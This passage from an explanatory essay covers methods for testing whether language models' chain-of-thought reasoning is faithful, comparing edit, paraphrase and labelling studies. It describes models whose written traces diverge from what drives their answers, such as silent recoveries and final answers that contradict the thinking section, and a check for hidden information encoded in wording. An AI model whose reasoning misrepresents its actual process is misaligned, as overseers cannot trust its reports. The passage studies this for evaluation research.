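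This finding could arise because larger models are better at reaching the answer internally. Better written repair can't explain it, since the comparison involved no false steps and the model without a trace had no room to write. Lanham and colleagues expected this result, reasoning that a model that can already predict the answer has less use for the trace. But a model that can do without a trace may still use one when it has it, like the model with a backup for its written 12, and the trace may also accurately describe what the model did.

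Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models and found similar trends in some of them. Weak models often favoured one letter, with or without a trace. To adjust for this, they divided the same-answer rate by the rate at which a model chose the same letter after they shuffled the options. The small models then no longer looked especially unfaithful, but larger Llama 2 models still looked less faithful than smaller ones. The adjusted score also correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect fit), so they doubted that it measures faithfulness.

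Some of that correlation comes from the adjustment itself. Suppose two models always give the same answer with and without a trace. One always chooses A, so shuffling the options never changes its letter, and its adjusted score is 1 / 1 = 1. The other always chooses the right answer, which keeps its letter in about a quarter of shuffles when there are four options, so its score is 1 / 0.25 = 4. The adjustment makes the second model look four times as unfaithful because it is more accurate.

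Written repair becomes a problem when someone extends the size result to inserted mistakes. Lanham and colleagues justified their shortcut by noting that, within one model, it ranked the eight tasks in much the same order as the edit tests did. That doesn't show that it would rank models in the same order, particularly if larger models are better at writing out corrections to mistakes. The same ambiguity appears in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), which used truncation and inserted errors. Its larger models depended less on the end of the trace, and the paper says they may have memorised answers or been able to recover from missing and false text.

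There may be no general trend with model size. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared 12 reasoning models on a different kind of test, in which a Claude Sonnet model judged faithfulness. Size explained very little of the variation in scores (R² = 0.07), and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56% and 81%.

### Which mistakes larger models repair

Evidence that larger models do repair more comes from Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, who tested 13 models on school maths problems. They gave each model the question and the first few steps of a solution, with or without an alteration, and had it finish. Because they also ran the unaltered version, they could subtract the errors that a model makes anyway. They used five alterations, with 100 problems for each:

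| Alteration | Example | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average accuracy, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | "9 * 4 = 15" | 96.4% | 78.4% |
| Changed unit | 240 minutes given as 14,400 seconds | 94.8% | 86.2% |
| False claim by the problem's author | "The problem author thinks 40+5=4" | 96.4% | 93.5% |
| Skipped steps | Solution breaks off at "Therefore, the answer is:" | 95.2% | 93.0% |
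| Extra steps | Irrelevant remarks among correct steps | 97.8% | 97.4% |

When a result is wrong, model size has a large effect that the averages hide. Accuracy fell from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B and from 96% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 99% to 96% for Qwen3 235B, and it didn't fall for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Aravindan and Kejriwal define robustness as altered accuracy divided by unaltered accuracy, and in their fitted line it rises by 0.194 for every tenfold increase in parameters. The exact slope is unreliable because they had to guess the sizes of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, but the open models alone show the same pattern.

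The continuations suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the altered steps and corrected them. When the altered solution gave a time in seconds, Sonnet wrote that the time was 180 minutes, "not 10800 seconds as incorrectly stated", and went on to reach the right answer. By the usual rule, these results would mean that Ministral 3B relies on its written steps and Sonnet ignores them, even though Sonnet read the step at least as carefully as a model that copied it. On a test of this kind, part of an apparent decline in faithfulness with size would come from larger models being better at repairing mistakes.

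Size mattered much less for the other four alterations, with a slope of 0.065 for changed units and about 0.03 or less for the other three.

- **Changed units.** The altered step was true. After reading that 10 × 16 minutes is 9,600 seconds, GPT-4o mini answered 9,600 and lost the mark, because the question had asked for minutes. Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that many of the questions don't name a unit at all. Some of the models that seemed to fail may have had nothing to repair.
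- **Skipped steps.** The altered solution breaks off much like a truncated trace, but models were free to keep writing. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out the missing steps and got the answer, while Ministral 3B guessed. Nine of the 13 models lost no accuracy at all.
- **Extra steps.** The original correct solution was still there. In one example, where the answer was 19, the irrelevant remarks also mentioned that Rachel was 19 years old and that 19 was her favourite number.

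The false claims produced a case that the correction for dilution can't handle. A problem described someone who did 30 squats and planned to do 5 more each day. The solution correctly reached 45, and the alteration added that the author thought 40 + 5 was 4. Ministral 8B decided that the daily increase must itself grow by 5 and answered 60, without using the 4. The alteration changed the answer without any uptake, which is the violation of the exclusion restriction described earlier.

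All of these models were continuing a solution from the dataset, which some of them called "the partial solution". It may be easier for a model to point out an error in someone else's working than in its own. The errors were also often conspicuous. A computer program chose the wrong results, and one altered solution gives three quarters of 4,000 as −8,528.

### Edits to reasoning models' own traces

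Von Recum and colleagues had each model continue its own trace. They chose 600 competition maths problems that all nine of their reasoning models had solved, along with 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. They cut each trace at five points, after roughly 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length, and applied seven interventions at each point:

- a correct next step written by another model
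- a paraphrase of everything up to that point
- random characters scattered through the latest step
- a paragraph from Wikipedia in place of the latest step
- a plausible but wrong next step
- a false mathematical fact
- the opening of a reasoning trace on an unrelated topic

The model then wrote eight continuations of each edited trace, which came to about 1.5 million continuations for maths alone.

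Von Recum and colleagues' main measure is majority robustness, the share of edited traces from which at least five of the eight continuations reach the right answer. This share can be close to 1 even when edits change 10% of answers. If an edit gives each continuation a 10% chance of reaching a wrong answer on every problem, at least five of the eight will still be right 99.5% of the time. The researchers also report how often all eight are right, which would be 43% in this example.

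Most models scored close to 1 on most interventions. These are some of the mean robustness scores for maths when the intervention came after 10% of the trace. The R1-Distill models are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and the number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Correct step | Wrong step | Wikipedia text | Unrelated opening | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
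| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.851 | 0.816 | 0.730 | 0.825 | 0.791 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.933 | 0.917 | 0.933 | 0.905 | 0.779 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.980 | 0.918 | 0.813 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.932 | 0.487 | 0.995 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.847 | 0.966 | 0.991 |

The seven interventions don't include a sham edit, but the correct step is an imperfect substitute for one. The smallest model scored 0.851 with a correct step and 0.816 with a wrong one, which is about 18 points below a perfect score. Only 3.5 of those points are due to the step being wrong. The rest would presumably have been lost whenever this model had to restart in the middle of a trace. For the larger models, the difference between a correct and a wrong step is too small to matter.

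Early edits generally did more harm than late ones, as Jia and Mu also found. After a wrong step, the smallest model's score rose steadily from 0.816 at the 10% point to 0.933 at the 90% point. A late edit leaves most of the correct solution in place, and sometimes the answer as well, so the model has less to recover. Late edits were sometimes more harmful, however. QwQ-32B scored 0.847 with early Wikipedia text but 0.765 with late Wikipedia text.

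The smallest model was usually the weakest, and repeated edits widened the gap. On logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest model, fell from 63% after one wrong step to 46% after five, while QwQ-32B still got 99% right. They also had models continue each other's edited traces. QwQ-32B recovered 97% of the traces the smallest model had begun. The smallest model recovered 67% of the traces QwQ-32B had begun, and 65% of its own. Recovery depended mostly on the model that wrote the continuation and very little on the model that wrote the beginning, which makes it a problem to treat the recovery rate as a property of the trace.

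Model size is only part of the explanation. EXAONE-Deep-32B was among the best models on most interventions, but it scored 0.487 after an early unrelated opening, far below the smallest model.

### Recovery lengthens the trace

An edit can change how much a model writes without changing its answer. QwQ-32B's traces were 16% longer than the originals after a wrong step and 8% longer after a correct one. Wikipedia text lengthened them by 167%, and the smallest model's traces by 665%. These figures exclude the inserted text. The wrong step had almost no effect on QwQ-32B's answers, but the extra length suggests that the model did some extra reasoning to deal with it, which a test that measures only answers would miss.

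Changes in trace length need a control as much as changes in answers do. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote traces that were 390% longer after a wrong step and 404% longer after a correct one, so recovery from the error doesn't explain the added length.

### Doubt phrases

Von Recum and colleagues noticed that model output often expressed doubt right after an intervention. When they inserted a false fact about multiplying by 9, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B continued, "Wait, no, that's not quite right." After the Wikipedia paragraph, it wrote that the text was about slavery and the Civil War, then went back to its two-digit number.

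To measure this, they had a language model label whether each of the 20 sentences after an intervention indicated an error or something irrelevant in the earlier reasoning. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences did. The share rose sharply after most interventions and returned to normal within about five sentences. The labels agreed with the majority of four human annotators on about 94% of 400 test sentences.

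Doubt was slightly more common in traces that reached the right answer. This is weak evidence that doubt helps, because a model that is better at noticing errors may both express more doubt and solve more problems. A better test is to add the doubt artificially. Von Recum and colleagues appended the word "Wait" after each intervention on the logic problems and measured the change in majority robustness. Robustness rose by 20.5 percentage points after an unrelated opening at the 10% point, but by only 0.9 after a wrong step at the same point, perhaps because most models already recovered from wrong steps without help.

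So a doubt phrase can cause recovery, at least when the model has gone off topic. It may work by making a change of direction more likely, since "wait" usually came before a check or a new approach in the traces that reasoning models learned from. But the word doesn't show that the model has found a mistake. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B also wrote "Wait" when the inserted step was correct, and then explained that the step was right. It is therefore necessary to read the text after the word to tell a correction from hesitation.

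### Why a paraphrase is not a neutral control

Paraphrasing seems like the obvious control for an inserted mistake because it changes the words but keeps the meaning. If the answer changes after the mistake but not after the paraphrase, the meaning must be responsible. Lanham and colleagues used paraphrase for a related purpose, to check whether models encode hidden information in their choice of words. They had a model reword the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, then let the original model write the rest. They didn't reword whole traces because the last sentences usually state the answer. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks, so the exact wording probably didn't matter. Individual answers could still have changed if about as many became right as became wrong.

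Paraphrasing often hurt reasoning models more than inserting a mistake did. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 0.988 after an early wrong step and 0.813 after an early paraphrase. Later paraphrases did less harm, but at the 90% point the model still scored 0.969, compared with 0.997 after a wrong step.

Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to the paraphrase removing expressions of doubt. Only 6.8% of the paraphrased sentences expressed doubt, less than half the normal rate. The models then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their new sentences. They also stopped sooner, and the paraphrase shortened R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's traces by 62% on average. A model told to preserve the content when paraphrasing treats phrases like "wait" and "let me check" as padding, but they affect what the original model does next.

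Some of the paraphrases may also have lost content. GPT-5.1 judged 7% of a sample of the maths paraphrases not equivalent to the originals. That could explain part of the 14-billion-parameter model's loss, but probably not all of it, because the same model recovered from outright errors almost every time.

The missing doubt isn't a complete explanation either. QwQ-32B's traces became 44% shorter after a paraphrase, and it still scored 0.991. EXAONE-Deep-32B lost nothing. Adding "Wait" after an early paraphrase raised majority robustness on the logic problems by only three points on average, though one word can't restore all the doubt the paraphrase removed. Simple classifiers identified paraphrased traces from the models' internal states with up to 99.6% accuracy, so the models represent reworded reasoning differently from their own. The comparison with interventions that changed one step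 favours the paraphrase, because it changed the whole trace up to the cut.

A control that changes answers by itself will distort the result. Suppose answers change in 2% of traces after a sham edit, 12% after a paraphrase and 15% after an inserted mistake. The mistake's effect is then 13 percentage points when measured against the sham edit, but 3 when measured against the paraphrase.

Inserting a mistake can cause the same problem. Suppose the original trace reads, "3 x 4 = 12. Wait, let me check that. 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, yes." A model asked to insert an error might replace all of this with "Multiplying 3 by 4 gives 14." This edit adds a false number, but it also removes the doubt and the check, either of which could have led the model being tested to catch the error. A better control is "Multiplying 3 by 4 gives 12", which differs only in the number. Comparing that control with a sham edit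 then shows the effect of the rewording.

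## Labelling what the model does after an edit

Reading a continuation can show whether the model really corrected a mistake or just wrote a stray "Wait", which comparing answers can't show. To use that information in a test, an experimenter has to label every continuation. The uptake share used in the correction for dilution comes from those labels. Separate labels for the text and the answer work better than the single label researchers often use, because a model can leave a mistake in its text and still answer correctly, or fix the mistake and then answer differently.

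### Separate labels for the text and the answer

The text label records what the continuation does with the edit. The answer label records whether the answer differs from that of the unedited trace. These are possible continuations of the pen trace after "3 x 4 = 14.":

| Text label | What the continuation does | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Says that the edited content is wrong and fixes it | "Wait, 3 x 4 is 12. 12 + 5 = 17." | "Wait, 3 x 4 is 12. 12 + 5 = 18." |
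| Bypass | Goes on as if the edited step were not there | "Adding the loose pens makes 17." | "Each box also has 5 loose pens. 3 x 9 = 27." |
| Uptake | Builds on the edited content | "14 + 5 = 19. Answer: 17." | "14 + 5 = 19." |
| Unresolved | Does none of these | "Is it 12 or 14? Answer: 17." | "Is it 12 or 14? Answer: 19." |

A scheme that assigns one label per case usually covers only three of these eight outcomes: correction or bypass with the answer unchanged, and uptake with the answer changed. The other five get whichever label seems closest.

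Some of those five occur. On the squats problem, Ministral 8B reread the question and never used the false equation, which is a bypass with a changed answer. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a correction with a changed answer. QwQ-32B had originally chosen option C. The inserted step listed option B as $1,500, but the question gave it as $1,000. QwQ objected that the user had provided the options, and then chose B.

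A model can also build on an edit and correct it later. One problem gave a tutor's pay as $10 an hour, and an edit to the reasoning changed it to $12. Qwen 2.5 72B calculated a total of $156, noticed the discrepancy, and recalculated the total as $130. This continuation needs both text labels, uptake and then correction. It counts as uptake in the adjustment for dilution because the model built on the edited number.

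When the answer changes, it helps to also record the new answer. In the pen problem, 19 follows from the edit, while 27 suggests something else went wrong.

### Errors that stay in the text

Unchanged answers are hardest to interpret when nobody reads the reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted mistakes into solutions to GSM8K school maths problems, then scored the reasoning and the final answer separately. The DeepSeek-R1 models answered correctly with the inserted error still intact in 55% to 78% of cases, and explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%. A test that checked only the answers would count nearly all of these models' successes as evidence that they didn't use the reasoning, while a test that checked only the reasoning would count most of them as failures.

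*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* suggests that the models corrected the error internally. The two labels can identify cases where this may have happened, but they can't confirm it. An error can also survive whether later steps use it (uptake) or work around it (bypass), so the text label still has to distinguish the two.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in unedited traces, where a model makes a mistake of its own and silently fixes it later. They found evidence of it only when the model had probably seen the problem during training. Silent recovery may therefore be much more common after inserted mistakes than after natural ones, which would make sense because an inserted mistake usually concerns something the model had just got right.

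A model can also reach a correct answer from faulty text by luck. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 unedited traces that contained a reasoning error but ended in the correct answer. Only two lacked a valid argument for that answer. In one, the model had to say whether a violin's resonance frequency would go up or down when a mute was fitted to the bridge. It said down, which happens to be correct, but the reason it gave was that the amplitude would fall.

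### Repair without reasoning training

Models don't need special training in long reasoning to repair an edited trace. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then made one change to the text that was meant to lead to a wrong answer, such as turning 60% of a price into 60% more than the price. The original model continued from the altered text as though it had written all of it. The last two models in the table are reasoning models:

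| Model | GSM8K, unedited | GSM8K, edited | MATH-500, unedited | MATH-500, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

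Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B recovered on more than 40% of the school maths problems and came close to QwQ on the harder MATH-500 problems. Silver and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies an ability that strong models already have. DeepSeek-R1 was far ahead of the others, but it was also by far the largest model in the test, so its lead can't be attributed to reasoning training alone.

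Some of the repairs by ordinary models were explicit. After an edit changed an overtime rate from 1.2 to 1.5 times normal pay, Llama 3.3 70B pointed out that the problem said 1.2 and recalculated. Other repairs were silent. When Gemma 2 27B had to add two people's weights, the edit changed the plus sign to a minus, and the text broke off at "125 pounds - 498 pounds". Gemma continued with "= 623 pounds", which gave the correct sum but left the equation false. Silver and colleagues didn't classify the repairs systematically, so their examples show that both kinds occur but not how often.

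### The difficulty gradient

Jia and Mu classified all 21,238 of their continuations. They started from 7,691 traces in which Gemma-2-9B-IT had reached the right answer in at least three steps. They changed one step about 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through, removed everything after it, and had Gemma continue. On GSM8K, they changed a number or swapped an arithmetic operator. On MMLU exam questions and BBH reasoning tasks, they inserted text that asserted a wrong answer, ruled out the right one, reversed a conclusion, drew a false analogy or contradicted a premise.

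Each continuation received one of three labels: silent bypass, self-correction or error propagation, in which the model follows the edited step to a wrong answer.

| Task | Accuracy before editing | Error propagation | Correction | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 94.5% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 36.3% | 41.5% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% | 21.7% | 37.4% |

Errors propagated more often on tasks that Gemma found harder. This also holds within MMLU, where the question format and the set of edits stay the same. The propagation rate was 7.5% for high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% for college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%. Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning is decorative on easy tasks and becomes "load-bearing" as a model approaches the limit of its ability.

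The comparison between datasets has an obvious problem, since only GSM8K received numerical edits. To separate difficulty from the type of edit, Jia and Mu also tried text edits on GSM8K and numerical edits on harder tasks. This is the propagation rate for each combination, with BBH's multistep arithmetic as the hard task:

| Type of edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
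| Text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of edit propagated more often on the harder task, so the low rate on GSM8K isn't simply due to the use of numerical edits. The size of the numerical error mattered little. The propagation rate stayed between 5.9% and 8.6% on GSM8K and between 64.5% and 68.1% on multistep arithmetic, whether Jia and Mu added 1 to a number, doubled it, or doubled it and added 3.

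On multistep arithmetic, however, numerical edits propagated 46 percentage points more often than text edits. Numerical edits propagated slightly less often than text edits on two other BBH tasks, evaluating Boolean expressions and counting objects. Jia and Mu suggest that numerical edits do damage only when the task itself is arithmetic.

They also fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations and attributed 98.8% of the variation it explained to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of edit. These figures make the effects of difficulty and edit type look more cleanly separated than they were, because the regression's highest level of difficulty, multistep arithmetic, contained only numerical edits. The regression therefore couldn't count the 46-point gap between the two types of edit on that task as an effect of edit type.

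### What the gradient shows

On hard tasks, a model may give more wrong answers after an edit even if it doesn't use its trace more. A model that struggles with a question is also worse at spotting a false step and recomputing the right value. It may switch to a wrong answer after any edit, even a harmless one, and Jia and Mu report no control with harmless edits that would measure this. Their selection of questions that Gemma got right makes such switches more likely on BBH, where a larger share of those questions were probably near the limit of its ability.

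Jia and Mu looked for direct signs of uptake by taking the tokens that appeared in the edited step but not in the original, and measuring what share of them reappeared in the continuation:

| Task | Bypass | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.4% | 37.6% |
| MMLU | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| BBH | 0.8% | 1.7% |

The share was higher after error propagation on every task, as expected if those continuations built on the edit. But the difference on GSM8K was modest, and some continuations labelled as bypass may have used the edited numbers and still reached the correct answer. On BBH, almost none of the new wording reappeared, even when the answer was wrong. The measure may not detect much there because the inserted text used common words, but it provides little evidence that using the edit caused the wrong answers.

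The low rate on GSM8K also depends on how the experimenter edits the trace. Gemma-2-9B-IT still got the right answer after 96.1% of Jia and Mu's edits, whereas the larger Gemma 2 27B was right only 12.1% of the time after Silver and colleagues' edits. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's test on the same dataset, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 95% to 39% after a wrong result. Gemma 2 27B solved 90.8% of the problems without an edit, so Jia and Mu's choice to test only problems their model had already solved can't explain such a large gap.

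A likelier reason is that about 78% of Jia and Mu's numerical edits on GSM8K swapped an operator. If the correct result remained next to the wrong operator, the model could continue from that result and still answer correctly. Silver and colleagues, by contrast, asked for changes that would lead to a wrong answer if followed. The 94.5% bypass rate is therefore weak evidence that written steps don't affect the answer on easy maths.

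### Other models and reasoning training

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's propagation rates were 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BBH, the same ordering as Gemma's. It was also less accurate than Gemma on all three before editing. When Jia and Mu inserted confident claims about the answer into its GSM8K traces, 97.7% of the continuations were empty, because Llama treated the claim as a final answer and stopped. Jia and Mu counted these cases as error propagation but left them out of their headline figures, because accepting an answer is different from reasoning with it. If the text and the answer were labelled separately, the text would be labelled "unresolved" and the answer "changed".

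DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the small reasoning model whose MMLU results appeared earlier, had lower propagation rates on MMLU and BBH than either of the others:

| Task | Accuracy before editing | Error propagation | Correction | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.4% | 2.7% | 46.0% | 51.3% |
| GSM8K | 38.5% | 5.1% | 10.9% | 83.9% |
| BBH | 20.2% | 16.8% | 42.3% | 41.0% |

This model's errors propagated less often on MMLU than on GSM8K. That fits the gradient, because the model was more accurate on MMLU, though Jia and Mu describe it as an exception. The model does stand out for its low propagation rates. On BBH, its errors propagated less than half as often as Gemma's, although it was much less accurate. How difficult a task is for the model is therefore only part of the explanation.

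Jia and Mu attribute the difference to a habit of self-checking that comes from reasoning training. Von Recum and colleagues provide some support for this. They asked models to find the first mistake in a faulty solution, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B found it in 50.8% of word-sorting problems, compared with 2.8% for the ordinary version. On multistep arithmetic, however, both versions found it about 76% of the time. The DeepSeek model may also have had a complete solution to copy from, because the edits came after its thinking section.

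### How much the labels depend on the judge

Jia and Mu began with a keyword rule that treated words such as "wait" and "actually" as signs of correction. The rule failed partly because some of the inserted text contained those words. They then had Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, judge the cases the rule couldn't settle.

To see how much the judge's instructions mattered, they wrote four versions and applied each to the 15,336 continuations that hadn't been labelled as error propagation. The share labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The share labelled as error propagation stayed the same only because they didn't relabel the continuations in that category, so its stability doesn't show whether a judge can recognise uptake.

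Much of the disagreement concerned text that uses the right value without comment. Under the main instructions, this counted as an implicit correction, while a stricter version required the text to address the error. In one example, the edited step gave the value of not(True) as True. Gemma continued, "not(True) and False = False and False = False", and answered False. This is a correction under the main instructions and a bypass under the stricter ones.

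The example has another flaw, which neither label would reveal. If Gemma had accepted the false claim, it would have evaluated "True and False", which is also False. The edit couldn't have changed the answer, so returning to that answer isn't self-repair. Experimenters can exclude such cases by working out beforehand what answer each edit implies.

A case from Aravindan and Kejriwal is harder to classify. After an edit changed the result of 40 − 7 to 89, Mistral Large began its continuation by proposing to "correct any mistakes". It then recalculated everything and used 33, without mentioning the 89 or identifying which step was wrong. The model seems to have reacted to the error, but by the definitions used here this is a bypass, and a labeller should note the general remark about mistakes separately.

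The main instructions also made the text label depend on the answer. If the model expressed a doubt without fully fixing the error, the judge had to label the text "correction" when the answer was right and "propagation" when it was wrong. If the model partly followed the edit but a second error led it back to the right answer, the judge had to label the text "bypass". That rule hides the cases that a separate text label would identify. Removing the final answer before labelling the text would keep the two judgments separate.

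### What human annotators found

Jia and Mu had two people independently label 500 of Gemma's continuations without seeing the existing labels. The annotators gave the same label in 97.4% of cases and always agreed on whether a continuation was error propagation. Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The annotators' perfect agreement shows only that they agreed on whether the final answer was wrong, which is usually easy to see. The written criteria told them to choose error propagation whenever it was wrong, so they did not have to judge whether the model had built on the edit.

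The annotators' labels matched the original labels on whether the error propagated in 96.2% of cases, but in only 76.0% when bypass and correction also had to match. Of 119 continuations originally labelled as corrections, the annotators moved 86 to bypass, and they moved only 13 from bypass to correction. Labels produced with the stricter instructions for correction matched the annotators' in 84% of cases, compared with 63% for the main instructions. The tables above therefore probably overcount corrections. The DeepSeek model's 46.0% on MMLU may also be too high, because it came from the same main instructions, but the annotators looked only at Gemma.

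The annotators also found scoring errors. Of 35 BBH continuations chosen because the rule had labelled them as error propagation, 14 had reached the right answer. In most of these, the answer-extraction program had picked up a stray letter "A". This problem may have inflated some of the highest propagation rates in BBH, such as the 87.1% for formal fallacies, where the answers are words.

In a random sample, the annotators found error propagation in 6 of 25 BBH continuations, compared with 11 in the original labels, and in 4 of 27 on MMLU and none of 8 on GSM8K. The datasets stay in the same order, but the samples are too small to establish a difference between MMLU and BBH. The differences among MMLU subjects are better evidence for the gradient, because the annotators confirmed all the error-propagation labels they checked in a separate MMLU sample.

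The same difficulty arises in hint tests. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to 10,276 traces from runs in which a hint had changed a model's answer. The share that acknowledged the hint was 74.4%, 82.6% or 69.7%, depending on the classifier. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked first of twelve under one classifier and seventh under another. The results differed partly because some classifiers checked for any mention of the hint, while another checked whether the model had treated it as a reason. Models can therefore be compared safely only if the same judge labelled them all with the same instructions, and even then another judge might reverse the result.

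### Whether forced continuation prevents re-derivation

Jia and Mu see a weakness in showing the model the whole edited trace and asking for an answer in a new turn, because the model can then derive the answer again from the question. They claim that it can't do this when it is forced to continue from the edited step.

During a forced continuation, the model's input still contains the question and any correct steps before the edit, and the model can use both every time it generates a token. It also has room to write out a new solution, which it wouldn't have if asked for an immediate answer. Forced continuation can't prevent the model from starting over, though it may make doing so less natural because the text is already in the middle of an argument.

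Jia and Mu's results suggest that re-derivation happens. They attribute the 94.5% bypass rate on GSM8K to Gemma reaching the answer through arithmetic shortcuts without using the edited text. In that case, it must be getting the numbers from the question or the earlier steps. In their illustration of a correction, the model also writes that "the problem says 3, not 7", which it could get only from the question. Measuring question-only accuracy would give some idea of how often the model can re-derive the answer from the question.

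### A score that gives credit for correction

Xiong and colleagues designed a score that does not count correction as evidence that a model ignored its trace. They used multiple-choice questions and inserted steps in which the model appeared to reread the answer options. Some of these steps gave the options different letters. Others changed the content of one option, usually the correct one, to make it wrong.

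Each inserted step came in two forms. The plain form began "Let me check the options again", and the other signalled a change of course with the words "Wait, a reliable external correction has just come in." Xiong and colleagues inserted the steps near the beginning, middle and end of each trace. A language model then judged whether the continuation explicitly corrected the step or followed it, and extracted the conclusion.

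A continuation scores 1 if it corrects the step and keeps the original conclusion, or if it follows the step and changes its conclusion as the step implies. The new conclusion must be the matching new letter if the letters have moved, but can be any different option if the content has changed. Every other continuation scores 0, and the faithfulness rate is the average score. In the pen problem, an explicit correction that ends in 17 and uptake that ends in 19 would both score 1. A silent recovery would score 0, although this does not settle whether it should count as unfaithful.

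These are the rates for six reasoning models. The first four columns of results are for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and the MMLU average covers only its questions on global facts:

| Model | Letters moved, plain | Letters moved, "Wait" | Option altered, plain | Option altered, "Wait" | GPQA average | MMLU average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28.8% | 39.5% | 53.7% | 60.1% | 45.5% | 57.2% |
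| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.5% | 45.6% | 47.9% | 58.4% | 46.1% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 41.6% | 61.4% | 53.7% | 63.5% | 55.0% | 64.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 46.4% | 62.9% | 55.5% | 66.4% | 57.8% | 68.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 40.4% | 68.8% | 54.3% | 68.9% | 58.1% | 65.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 40.4% | 62.6% | 57.4% | 63.2% | 55.9% | 68.2% |

Larger models generally scored higher, the opposite of what Lanham and colleagues found when they compared answers with and without a trace. Part of the reason may be that catching an error raises a model's score. Models reached the expected conclusion more often when they explicitly corrected the edit than when they followed it.

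On GPQA, every model scored higher when the inserted step began with "Wait". Xiong and colleagues suggest that such a step prompts the model to re-evaluate its reasoning. But these steps, unlike the plain ones, were also presented as coming from a reliable outside source, so the models may have responded to the claim of authority.

The text labels also don't include one for bypass. In the instructions for plain steps with an altered option, "following" includes continuing as if the misleading element had never appeared. In one example, the inserted step moved 19% from letter B to letter C, and QwQ chose "B) 19%" without comment. This scores 0 because it counts as following with the wrong conclusion, even though the text doesn't follow the step. When the step alters an option, a model that bypasses it and happens to give a different answer scores 1. A sham edit would show how often that happens.

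Xiong and colleagues also found that a model's final answer can differ from the conclusion of its thinking section. When they ended thinking sections with a wrong conclusion, the final answer on GPQA matched it 40.8% of the time for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 19.5% for QwQ. In one case where the thinking section ended by choosing B, QwQ answered B when it had to answer immediately, but A when it could write an explanation first.

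For a reasoning model, experimenters should record both the conclusion of the thinking section and the final answer, and label any explanation between them. Otherwise, they could classify a recovery as silent even though the model openly corrected the error in its explanation.

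## What a recovery says about faithfulness

Labelling a continuation doesn't settle what a recovery means. Suppose a model returns to 17 after an experimenter changes "3 x 4 = 12" to "3 x 4 = 14". There are three conclusions someone might draw:

- Any recovery shows that the written text wasn't driving the answer.
- Only a silent recovery shows this, because a model that openly corrects an error must have read it.
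- A recovery shows that the model is competent enough to get past an error, and leaves the faithfulness of its trace undecided.

### What an explicit correction shows

Jia and Mu treat every recovery as a case in which the text did not determine the answer. But a model that writes "3 x 4 is 12, not 14" has almost certainly read the edited step, because 14 does not appear in the question. An experimenter can confirm this by inserting 15 or 113 instead and seeing whether the new number appears in the correction. A stray "let me double-check" would fail this test because it doesn't mention the inserted number.

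Even so, the model may not have used its corrected line to reach the answer. It could have worked out 17 from the question and added the correction only to make the solution consistent. One way to test this is to change the correction to "3 x 4 is 13, not 14" and see whether the answer becomes 18. Xiong and colleagues' score gives full credit for an explicit correction without this test, so a model can get full credit for reading the trace without using it to reach the answer.

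### Sorting recoveries by hand

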